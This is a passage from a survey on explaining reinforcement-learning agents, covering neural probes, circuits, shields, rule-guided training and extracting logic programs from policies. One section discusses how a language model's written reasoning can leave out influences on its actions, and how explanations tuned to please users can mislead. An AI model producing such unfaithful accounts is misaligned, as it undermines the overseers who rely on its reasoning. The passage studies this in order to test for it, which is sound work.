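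About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and a variation, to check that the variations were easier. People did better on 13 of the 15 variations, while the neural agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the most robust agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. IMPALA's average was still above that of human experts.

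Readable agents of the kind Delfosse and colleagues built did better, losing less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the agents that work from lists of objects, but most changes to gameplay still affected them. A policy made of explicit tests on named objects can therefore depend on accidental features of its training, much as a neural network can.

A drop in score shows that the agent relied on something the variation changed or that it can't cope with unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show which. Somebody also has to think of the right variation. Blüml and colleagues write that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. That may be true for agents that nobody can read, but in Pong the decision tree suggested which variation to try.

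### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A different approach is to look inside the network for the information it uses. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability when they aim to work out how the network computes its output. Sokoban has become a test case because a good player has to plan ahead. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks studied have no built-in model of the game's rules and no explicit instruction to plan.

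Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network nevertheless represents its future moves. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". For each answer, it computes a weighted sum of the 32 activations for that square, and it chooses the answer with the highest sum.

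These probes did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network was still refining a plan.

However, a probe can pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the agent did. Call the activations for one square g, and the probe's weights for an answer k, such as "down", w. The intervention replaces g with

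g′ = g + w

which pushes the network towards representing k at that square. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases. In puzzles where the choice was between two routes for a box, it pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%.

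Adding random weights of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% figure varied widely between sets of random weights, but the gap between the intervention and random weights is still large. The evidence is weaker in the first layer, where the intervention on the box's route worked in 56.2% of cases and random weights worked in 31.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then showed that people can read the plan in a network of the same design without a probe. The network's hidden state, which it carries from one step to the next, consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In one of these, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box there to the right. Other channels hold the next action or the locations of objects. They found no clear meaning for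 21 channels.

They checked these labels in two ways. First, they erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, which lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Second, they changed individual channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that represent box movements, but in only 53.2% for those that represent the agent's own movements. They attribute the lower figure to these channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

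Once they knew what the channels meant, they could also read some of the weights. In a "right" channel, when the number at one square is high, certain weights raise the number at the next square to the right. The network applies the same weights everywhere on the board, so they work rather like a rule with variables: if a box will be pushed right from X, and Y is the next square to the right of X, then the box will probably be pushed right from Y. Other weights extend the path backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

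This description was good enough for them to edit the network. They had trained the network only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board. This is a single example, but people usually expect to make this kind of edit only in a program with readable parts.

This resembles a rule trace only in part. Once the labels exist, a person can quickly read the plan from the activations while the agent plays. But producing the labels took a research project, and they apply to one network, although automatic labelling gave similar results for four others with the same design. That design also helped, because it gives each square of the board its own place in the network. The description is also incomplete, since erasing the channels outside the plan still made the agent worse, and more than a fifth of the 96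 channels have no label.

Some answers are also not encoded in any channel. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, and it prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no number in the plan channels that gets worse as a path gets longer. Paths grow by a few squares at a time, so a short path usually connects the box to the target first and then suppresses its rivals. To learn why the agent chose one route over another, a person has to watch how the activations change over time. In a logic program, the preference might be a rule about path length, and the trace would include that rule's name.

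### Circuits in language models

Language models are much larger than the Sokoban network, and their activations do not correspond to a board. Researchers therefore often study one behaviour at a time and look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce that behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains.

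Finding circuits by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate the search. *MechRL* (2026) treats it as a reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent removes connections from GPT-2 small, an early and small language model, while trying to keep a given behaviour intact. After training on twelve behaviours, the same agent also found working circuits for seven others. These circuits included the components that earlier researchers had identified for those behaviours. The agent is itself a neural network, but nobody has to trust it because the circuits it finds can be tested separately.

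The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is the number of connections the agent could remove. A filter currently has to narrow the choices before the search begins. Success on GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on the far larger models that people now use as agents.

Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the most extensive set of explanations for a larger language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rests on experiments with particular prompts, and that each circuit explains only its own prompt. A proof tree likewise covers only one case, but someone who has one can usually look up the rules it uses and see what they would do with other facts. Doing the same for a language model requires deciphering its weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues partly did for the much smaller Sokoban network.

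### Written reasoning as a trace

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, resembles a rule trace more closely than any other network output does. If a language model controlled the corridor robot, it might write that Ana is in the next cell, that robots should not hit people, and that it will therefore stop. The text is in plain language, names the objects involved, and gives the steps in order.

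PyReason logs each change as it makes it, whereas a language model produces its written reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces that reasoning to match the computation that leads to the action. The written reasoning may still be part of the cause of the action, because the model takes what it has already written as input for what comes next, but other parts of the cause may never appear in the text.

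Lipton described the danger before chains of thought were common. He discusses a system in which one model chose the actions in a game and a second model explained them in words. The researchers had trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its output could sound right without describing how the first model chose its actions. He adds that people may have the same problem, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. He also warns that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy users may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

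A chain of thought has a better chance of being faithful than those explanations, because the same model writes the text and chooses the action, and the text comes first. People still have to test whether it is faithful. One test is to change the input. Suppose somebody adds a note to the robot's instructions saying that the operator likes robots to stop in cell b. If the robot now stops where it would otherwise have driven on, but its reasoning mentions only Ana, the text has left out something that changed the action. Another test is to change the text. If an experimenter deletes the sentence about Ana and the robot still stops, the action did not depend on that sentence, or at least not on it alone.

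Both tests can show that a chain of thought is unfaithful, but neither can show that it is complete. A model that mentions the note about the operator may still leave out another influence that nobody thought to test. Researchers can estimate how often a model omits a particular kind of influence by repeating the tests, but a user can't tell from that estimate whether a given explanation is faithful.

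A model's apparent corrections in writing can also be misleading, because the text alone is evidence only of what the model writes. Bush and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, appears to correct itself in its chains of thought. They saw something similar in the Sokoban network, which dropped a route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. There, though, they could show that the plan mattered by changing it and watching the agent take another route.

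## Agents in which rules and networks share the work

Many agents combine a neural network with a logic program, often to speed up training or to rule out dangerous actions. The program can still log every rule it applies, but the log covers only what the rules compute. The table lists four common ways of dividing the work.

| What the rules do | What a trace covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
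| Simulate the world | How each action changed the world | Why the network chose the action |
| Block forbidden actions | Why an action was forbidden | Why the network preferred one permitted action to another |
| Guide a network during training | Which actions the rules recommended at each training step | Why the trained network acts as it does |
| Choose the action | How the action follows from the facts | Whether the facts are true and the rules are right |

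The corridor robot and agents that learn a policy made of rules belong in the last row. Even in these agents, a network may supply the facts, for example by recognizing Ana in a camera image.

### A battle game with a simulator made of rules

Agents usually train in a simulator before use. In *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023) replaced the simulator with a logic program. Their software, PyReason-gym, connects PyReason to learning agents through OpenAI Gym, a standard interface. The agent sends an action, PyReason applies the rules of the game, and the agent receives the new state and a reward.

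The game takes place on an 8 × 8 grid with impassable mountains. The red and blue teams each have a base, and a team wins by reaching the other's base first. A deep Q-network, a neural network that computes the estimates used in Q-learning, controls red. In the basic game, this network has a single hidden layer, receives four numbers giving the positions of the two agents, and chooses among five actions. Blue follows a fixed policy of moving closer to red's base with probability 0.7 and otherwise acting at random.

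In an advanced version, each agent also has three bullets, and a team can win by shooting all its opponents. The network then has nine actions and three more inputs, for the number of enemy bullets in flight and the position of the nearest one. Red gains 250 points for a win and 400 for shooting an opponent. It loses 250 points for a defeat, 200 for being shot, 200 for trying to enter a mountain or leave the map, and 2 for each valid action.

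One reason for using rules was speed. When the agents acted at random, PyReason was between ten and nearly a thousand times faster than StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that researchers also use as a simulator. AFSIM, a US Department of Defense simulator, was about as fast as PyReason when each agent took few actions, but orders of magnitude slower when each took many. PyReason was probably faster partly because it leaves out AFSIM's detailed modeling of aerial warfare, which a grid game does not need.

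Mukherji and colleagues also checked whether policies trained in PyReason work in the other two simulators. They saved policies at several points in training and had each one play 500 basic games in all three. These are the shares of games that red won:

| Agents per team | Training epochs | PyReason | StarCraft II | AFSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544,000 | 43.0% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 760,000 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
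| 5 | 352,000 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 1,536,000 | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.0% |

The half-trained policies are better evidence that the simulators reproduce the same game. A nearly perfect policy might win in any simulator, but one that wins 43% of its games in PyReason would probably do better or worse elsewhere if the games differed. However, the researchers had built the same scenario, with the same dynamics, into all three simulators. The results therefore show that PyReason's rules reproduce this game well, not that the policy could play an ordinary StarCraft match. When the network moves to another simulator, it also runs without the program that wrote the trace. Mukherji and colleagues acknowledge that the slower simulator may lack PyReason's explanations and safety rules.

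A further experiment used delayed rules. Each team had two agents, one of which could act only every second step and took two steps to complete a move. A policy that received only the current observations reached a win rate of 59%, and one that also received the previous step's observations reached 85%. Both figures are the best of up to 50 evaluations during training. The second policy learned more slowly at first, and its agents took more actions per win, averaging 18.01 against 15.51.

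Mukherji and colleagues credit the gain to dropping the Markov assumption that only the present state matters. But both policies trained on the same game with the same delays, and they differed in what the network received. The extra observations probably helped because current positions do not reveal whether a slow agent is halfway through a move. The trace would show when each move began and ended, but not how the network used those observations.

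### Six steps of the published trace

Mukherji and colleagues print part of a trace from the advanced game. The grid's cells are numbered from 0 in the bottom left corner to 63 in the top right, with eight to a row. Red therefore moves down from cell 24 to cell 16. The rule for moving down is:

```
m_Down_on:  moveDown(A)  if  agent(A), moveDir(A,down), atLoc(A,X),
                             downLoc(Y,X), blocked(Y):[0,0]
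```

An agent in cell X moves down if it has chosen to and the cell below, Y, is known not to be blocked. The other conditions must have the value [1,1].

At step 16, the trace has one row. It names `red-agent-1`, the predicate `moveDown`, the change from [0,0] to [1,1], and the rule `m_Down_on`. At step 17, one rule switches the move off again, a second makes it true that red is in cell 16, and a third makes it false that red is in cell 24. Then `m_Down_on` fires again. Put together, the rows for the six steps describe this sequence:

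| Step | Red's cell | Red's next move | Blue's bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | down | |
| 17 | 16 | down | |
| 18 | 8 | down | fired to the left, in cell 3 |
| 19 | 0 | up | in cell 2 |
| 20 | 8 | up | in cell 1 |
| 21 | 16 | | in cell 0 |

A reader can check every change of position in the log. Tracing red's arrival in cell 16 backwards leads to `m_Down_on` and then to `moveDir(red-agent-1,down)`, where the derivation ends because no rule derives that atom. The network selected the move down, and the program received it as a fact. The log therefore shows that red moved down and that nothing was in the way, but not why the network selected that move.

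Mukherji and colleagues nevertheless offer a reason for the turn at step 19. They write that red "has seemingly learned to predict the bullet path and evade it". This is their own inference, which they signal with "seemingly". The rows are consistent with it, since red leaves cell 0 one step before the bullet arrives. The network also receives the position of the nearest bullet as an input.

But they are also consistent with other explanations. Cell 0 is a corner, so red would have lost 200 points by moving down or left, and moving right would have taken it towards the bullet. Blue's base is in the top left corner, so red would also move up if it were simply trying to win. That could explain the second move up, since the first had already taken red out of the bullet's row. It does not explain why red went down to the corner.

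One could test these explanations by giving the network the same inputs with the bullet removed. If it still selected the move up, the bullet was not needed to explain the move. If it selected something else, the test could continue with bullets in other rows, to see whether the network reacts to the bullet's path or only to its presence. Mukherji and colleagues do not report such a test, though the simulator would make it easy to set up. The *pyreason gym* code repository has instructions for changing the starting positions and the location of the mountains.

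The traces still helped them adjust the penalties. They had started with a penalty of 400 for being shot, but saw in the traces that red was hiding behind mountains instead of trying to win. They halved the penalty, which gave what they call a more balanced policy. They also saw that an agent with a high penalty for firing without ammunition stopped shooting altogether, so they lowered that penalty to 10.

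In both cases the trace showed the designers what the agent was doing, in terms they could read. They guessed the cause and tested the guess by changing the reward and retraining. They do not report win rates from before and after these changes, but the method is sound and did not require them to know how the network chose its actions.

The project page *pyreason gym rl* states that the simulator lets people learn interpretable policies "defacto", but the paper is more careful. It notes that one can regard the trained policy as a set of rules, but that the bodies of these rules consist entirely of ground atoms. Such a rule would apply only when red is in one particular cell and blue in another, and the basic game has up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs. Such a list records what the network does in every state, but it contains no general condition such as "if an enemy is near".

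### Rules that block actions

The rule `m_Down_on` prevents red from walking into a mountain, which the 200-point penalty only discourages, because the rule fires only if the cell below is known to be free. Researchers call this shielding. The open-world assumption is cautious here, since red cannot enter a cell whose status is unknown. In the corridor, the same assumption let the robot keep driving towards Ana because the unknown atom was a condition for stopping.

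A shield inside the simulator protects the agent only in the simulator. More often, the shield is a separate component that stays with the agent. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it either before the network's decision, where it gives the network a list of safe actions, or after the decision, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

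In their method, the designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time. One of their examples requires a valve, once opened, to stay open for at least three seconds. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It computes in advance the states from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent does, and the shield keeps the agent out of those states. A car heading for a cliff, for instance, has to brake long before the edge.

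The guarantee holds however the network works, but it depends on a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything the real environment might do. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating existing policies as a black box. A shield therefore suits a network that nobody can read, but it reveals little about that network. If r1 and r2 shielded a neural robot that stopped for Ana, the trace would explain why the robot could not drive on. The trace for a left turn in an empty corridor would show only that no rule forbade the turn.

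Even when a shield intervenes, the rules may not explain the whole action. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a variant in which the network gives the shield a ranked list of actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The rules then explain why the robot rejected its first choice, but the network's ranking determined what it did instead. The paper also discusses a shield built from explicit rules about duties, which lets a person link a blocked action to the duty it would have violated. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues block an action because it leads to a state from which the environment can force a violation. This reason is less direct, since a person has to work out how the environment could force the violation to understand it.

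Other shields allow a small amount of risk. The workflow in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state and hides the unsafe actions from the agent at each training step. In one test, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the risk threshold, set to 0.01 or 0.001, determines how far from the lava it has to stay.

But a limit on the risk of each step does not always limit the total risk. In an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a shield permits one action in the first state and another in the next, but an agent that takes both has a more than 10% chance of ending in the bad state, which is over the limit. A log of this shield would contain two permitted actions and no sign that their combined risk was too high.

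Probabilistic logic shields do not block actions outright. A logic program with uncertain facts computes the probability P(safe | s,a) that action a is safe in state s, and the shield uses it to adjust the network's policy π:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s,a) × π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s,a′) × π(a′ | s)

The sum runs over all actions a′, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the network gives driving on a probability of 0.9 and stopping 0.1, while the program puts the probability of safety at 0.2 for driving on and 1 for stopping. The products are 0.18 and 0.1, so the shielded robot still drives on with a probability of 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64%. The trace shows how the program arrived at 0.2, but the robot's action also depends on the network's 0.9 and on chance.

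These shields usually look only one or a few steps ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend them to longer stretches of behaviour called options, such as "drive to the next intersection". They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the probability that the agent will complete a whole option safely. After each step, they move the critic's estimate towards

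P(safe | s,a) × [ β + (1 − β) × P̂(safe | s′,o) ]

where β is the probability that option o ends in the new state s′, and P̂ is the critic's current estimate for the rest of the option. If the next step is 99% safe, the option continues, and the critic puts the rest at 50%, the target is 0.495. Rules account for the 0.99, but the 0.5 comes from a network.

In a simulated city where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and a military zone, this reduced total safety violations during training by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero. Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. The agent became safer because it looked further ahead, but the part of the shield that looks ahead has no rule trace.

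### Rules that guide training

Rules can also help a network learn without constraining its final behaviour. In DoorKey, a standard test, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key, open the door of the same colour and walk to a goal. It receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so an agent that starts with random actions may take a very long time to learn anything.

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) describes SR-DQN, a method that gives a deep Q-network advice in the form of rules. One rule recommends picking up a key if it has the same colour as a door and the agent is not carrying anything. An earlier system learned the rules on a 5 × 5 grid with one key. They may be incomplete or wrong on larger grids, so SR-DQN uses them as recommendations.

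A deep Q-network usually takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. SR-DQN changes both choices. When it explores, it gives each action the rules recommend a weight of ρ and every other action a weight of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the designer's confidence in the rules. With five actions, one recommendation and ρ = 0.8, the recommended action is chosen with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, compared with 0.2 in ordinary exploration. At ρ = 0.5, all the weights are equal and the rules have no effect on exploration.

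When SR-DQN is not exploring, it multiplies each estimate Q(s,a) by 1 + ε × w, where w is the action's weight, and takes the action with the highest result. Because ε falls during training, the rules lose influence. The multiplication favours recommended actions only if the estimates are positive. A negative estimate, such as the corridor robot's −4 for driving on, would become lower. This problem should not arise in DoorKey or OfficeWorld, the other test, because neither has negative rewards.

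On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, SR-DQN learned about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network. With two or four keys, only one of which fits the door, its average return was more than twice as high. On a 16 × 16 grid with one or two keys, it was the only method tested that achieved an acceptable return, but with four keys every method did poorly. Applying the rules increased training time by 1.3% to 5%. Adjusting the estimates alone worked almost as well as the full method.

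*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) applies the idea to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a network to output action probabilities directly. It tests two versions. H-PPO-Product multiplies the probability of each recommended action by 1 + λε, where λ, at most 1, is the confidence in the rules, and then rescales the probabilities. If five actions are equally likely and λ and ε are both 1, a single recommended action goes from 0.2 to 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33.

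H-PPO-SymLoss adds a term to the training objective and does not intervene when the agent chooses actions. It builds a reference policy that gives recommended actions a higher probability. If an action turns out better than expected, the added term raises its probability until it is a fixed margin above the reference, typically 20%, so the probabilities of recommended actions can rise further. But the term has little effect until the agent has had some success.

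The results fit this difference. In the hardest version of DoorKey, which has a 16 × 16 grid and four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return. In WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours, H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO on a task with two colour sequences. In OfficeWorld, where an agent fetches things and visits rooms, H-PPO-SymLoss achieved the highest returns on the harder tasks, although it learned more slowly at first.

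### What remains after training

By default, Murari and colleagues reduce the influence of the rules to zero, so the finished agent is an ordinary neural policy. A log of every recommendation the rules made during training would only record how the network learned. If the agent then picks up a key, removing the rules would not change that action, because they no longer take part in the decision.

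Citing the rules as the agent's reasons could even be wrong. In one OfficeWorld task, the agent must collect both coffee and mail before going to the office, but the rules come from a simpler task without mail. Under these rules, an agent with coffee should go to the office whether or not it has the mail. An agent that fetches the mail first acts correctly but against the rules that guided its training.

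SR-DQN does not fully remove the rules' influence. In the experiments, ε stops at 0.3 in DoorKey and 0.05 in OfficeWorld. If the designer keeps the adjustment in the deployed agent, a log can include the estimates before and after it. A reader could then see whether the recommendation changed the action, although the estimates would still come from the network. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli write that their method enhances interpretability, but their experiments measure returns and training time, not whether anyone can explain the trained agent better.

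One can also derive new rules from a trained agent. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, observe what the agent does and search for rules that describe it, using predicates that a person has chosen. They measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour, which they call the activation rate. They do this separately for each action, which can show that the rules describe one action well and another badly. They also compare rules from different stages of training to see whether the agent's strategy has changed even though its return has not.

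Rules of this kind summarize behaviour, and a high activation rate does not show that the network uses their conditions. For example, a rule about following the ball would have closely matched the behaviour of the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle.

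## Learning a policy that is itself a logic program

A trace covers the decision itself only if the logic program chooses the action. A designer can write such a program by hand, as with the corridor robot, but there are also ways to learn one. Some methods attach numerical weights to candidate rules and train those weights much like a network's. Others train a network first and then look for rules that choose the same actions. With either approach, the rules a person reads can differ from what the agent computes.

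### Training the weights of rules

A neural network learns by calculating how a slight change to each weight would affect the result, then moving every weight a little in the better direction. An ordinary rule can't be adjusted this way because it is either in the program or not. In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette solved this problem with differentiable inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples. It gives candidate rules weights and lets atoms have any truth value from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight produces a small change in the conclusions. In 2019, Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo applied the method to reinforcement learning in a system called Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning.

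A simplified version for the corridor robot shows how this works. Suppose the designer knows that the robot should stop for something in the next cell, but not for what:

```
c1:  stop(R)  if  near(R,P), person(P)
c2:  stop(R)  if  near(R,P), box(P)
```

The rules have weights w₁ and w₂, which the program converts into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / ( exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) )

It multiplies the truth values of a rule's conditions to find out how far the body holds. With one object P nearby, the probability of stopping is

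π(stop | s) = p₁ × v(near) × v(person) + p₂ × v(near) × v(box)

where v is the truth value of each condition. If the training data are recordings of an expert, the aim is to make the expert's actions probable. The loss is L = −log π(a | s), where a is what the expert did, and each weight moves in the direction that lowers it:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η × ∂L/∂wᵢ

The step size is η. Suppose both weights start at 0, so each share is 0.5. Ana is in the next cell and the expert stops the robot. Only c1 applies, so π(stop | s) is 0.5. The derivative is −0.5 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂. With η = 1, the weights become 0.5 and −0.5, and the share of c1 rises to 0.73. More examples like this would bring it close to 1, making the policy almost the same as c1 alone. But if the examples are mixed, training may end with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and neither rule alone would describe the policy.

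In reinforcement learning there is no expert to copy. The agent tries an action and compares the result with what it expected. The difference is the advantage A, and the update becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η × A × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂wᵢ

When the robot stops for Ana, c1 gains weight if the result is better than expected and loses weight if it is worse. PPO also limits how far the policy can change at once.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn from recordings of people playing the Atari games Asterix, Seaquest and Freeway. The program also multiplies truth values for "and". For "or", it combines two values a and b into a + b − ab. It applies the rules for a fixed number of steps, so that one rule's conclusion can satisfy another rule's condition. An action's score is then the highest value that any of its rules has reached.

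Experts supply the rules in this system, and the program learns only their weights. NUDGE, a successor to Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning, instead uses a trained neural agent to guide the search for candidate rules, and more recent systems use a large language model to write them.

### Sharing control with a network

Logic policies often struggle with fast, low-level reactions such as dodging a missile. BlendRL therefore trains a logic policy and a neural policy together and mixes their outputs. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, extend BlendRL and give the formula for the mixture:

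π(a | s) = β × π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β) × π_logic(a | s)

The neural policy receives the screen image, and the logic policy receives a list of objects. The blending weight β, between 0 and 1, depends on the situation, and rules can set it too. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach a child, the blending rules give more weight to the neural policy when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is nearby.

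Suppose the rules give "go right" a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.1. With β = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.7, nearly all of it from the rules. If a monkey approaches and β rises to 0.9, the probability falls to 0.18, half from the rules and half from the network. A log of β and both probabilities would show how much the rules contributed to each action, but no rule would explain the network's share.

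The training objective also slightly favours mixing. It includes a bonus of 0.01 × H, where

H = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β)

This is zero when one policy has full control and highest at β = 0.5. Shindo and colleagues include it to keep the agent from ignoring one of its two policies. But it also discourages the case where a rule trace would explain the whole decision. Skiing is an exception among their three games, because its blending program always gives control to the logic policy.

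GRAIL learns what relations such as "left of" mean in each game, whereas BlendRL uses definitions written by people. This makes training harder. The agent can't tell whether a rule is useful until it knows what the rule's predicates mean, but it can only learn their meanings through the rules that use them. Shindo and colleagues therefore start with a simplified game without enemies, switch off the neural policy and keep the rule weights fixed. A language model has already written the rules, so the agent learns only the predicates' meanings at this stage. They then freeze the meanings, bring back the enemies, and train the neural policy and the blending from scratch.

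They report that GRAIL matched or outperformed both BlendRL and a purely neural PPO agent in the simplified games. In the full games, they found a trade-off between collecting reward and achieving the main goal, such as reaching the child. GRAIL's better result therefore comes from the simplified games, which lack the enemies that BlendRL's neural policy is meant to handle.

### Rules that choose between skills

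An agent can also use rules only for its larger decisions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) argues that rules for individual joystick movements soon become too numerous to read. In its system, NEXUS, rules choose a skill, such as "go to the surface", and a separate neural network for that skill chooses the movements. People or a language model write the rules, rather than extracting them from a trained network. A language model can also write the reward function used to train each skill.

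In the fully symbolic version, the rules' conditions never overlap, so every choice of skill traces back to exactly one rule. Such rules are hard to write. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine may be low on oxygen while an enemy is close, and the right choice depends on how low and how close. A second version lets several rules apply at once, and a network chooses among the skills they permit. Like a shield, these rules explain why a skill was available, but not always why the agent preferred it.

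Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They report that NEXUS was competitive with deep reinforcement learning and held up better when they simplified the games. In Seaquest, the ordinary neural agents mostly shot enemies, while NEXUS agents learned the skills more evenly. All the agents received the objects directly from the game, so the tests do not show how well the rules would work with errors in perception. The symbolic version's trace can show that the submarine surfaced because its oxygen was low, but it will not explain the steering if the submarine hits a shark on the way up.

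### Rewriting a network as a Prolog program

Extraction starts from a network that already works. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns trained PPO policies into Prolog programs that can play the game on their own. In the first test, KeyDoor, the agent has to fetch a key, open the locked door between two rooms and reach a goal in the other room. It gains 1 point at the goal and loses 0.01 points per step. The game has 16,944 reachable states, so a computer can go through all of them.

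The method first records the network's most probable action in every state. It then builds a list of rules one at a time, favouring rules that cover many states and are usually right, and ends with a default action for the remaining states. Finally, it tries edits to the list, such as adding, moving or deleting a rule, and keeps an edit only if the program's return increases. The game is small enough for the method to calculate the return exactly.

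One of the finished programs chooses its actions like this, in slightly simplified notation:

```
1  move(D)      if  dir_to(goal,D)
2  pickup       if  on_key, not door_open, not same_room_goal
3  move(D)      if  dir_to(key,D)
4  toggle       if  adj_door, carrying_key
5  move(D)      if  dir_to(door,D), carrying_key
6  pickup       if  not adj_door
7  move(up)
8  move(right)
```

The program applies the first rule whose conditions hold. The atom `dir_to(goal,D)` is true if there is a clear path to the goal and D is the first step along it, so rule 1 applies only once the door is open. Rule 8 never applies, because rule 7 has no conditions. A trace that names only rule 5 gives an incomplete reason. The agent moves to the door because it has the key and rules 1 to 4 did not apply.

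Garrido-Merchán extracted programs from 15 fully trained networks and 15 whose training he had stopped early. The programs from the fully trained networks had six rules and all achieved the best possible return, 0.812, which was on average 0.038 more than the networks achieved. The programs from the undertrained networks averaged 0.603 before editing, and 10 of the 15 did worse than their network. This average, like those below, leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of runs. After at most two edits each, 14 of the 15 reached the best possible return and the last reached 0.811, although the abstract claims the best return for every run.

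The edits made the programs play better but did not make them describe the networks more accurately. The programs from the undertrained networks chose a different action from the one their network preferred 29.2% of the time before editing and 31.5% afterwards. Garrido-Merchán therefore regards the edited program as a repair of the network, not a faithful copy.

Because a program is readable, someone can also look for the fault before trying edits. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weaker programs to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. It proposed four edits, all of which increased the return, and all three programs reached the optimum. The automatic search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per program to reach it. This was a small test on selected programs, but nobody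 could have made a comparable repair by reading network weights.

### What a disagreement costs

A program that agrees with its network 95% of the time may play just as well or fail completely, depending on the other 5%. Garrido-Merchán first gives a bound for the worst case:

J(network) − J(program) ≤ 2 × R × ε / (1 − γ)²

J is the return, R the largest reward or penalty in a single step, γ the discount factor, and ε the fraction of the time that the program disagrees with the network's preferred action. The bound compares the program with a version of the network that always takes its preferred action. For the fully trained networks, ε is 0.05, R is 0.99 and γ is 0.99, so the bound only guarantees that the program scores at most 990 points less than that version. The bound is too loose to be useful, because no agent can earn more than 1 point in KeyDoor.

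It is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement is as costly as possible. An exact formula uses the actual costs:

J(network) − J(program) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s)

The sum is over the states where the program and the network choose different actions. The weight d(s) is the share of its time the network spends in state s, with early steps counting more. A(s) is what the program would gain by taking the network's action once in s and then returning to its own rules. In all 15 runs with fully trained networks, A(s) was never positive, so the program lost nothing by disagreeing with the network, and it was 0.073 points ahead.

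Calculating A(s) requires an exact model of the game and a list of its states. For larger tasks, Garrido-Merchán had to let the programs play and measure their scores.

### Programs for larger tasks

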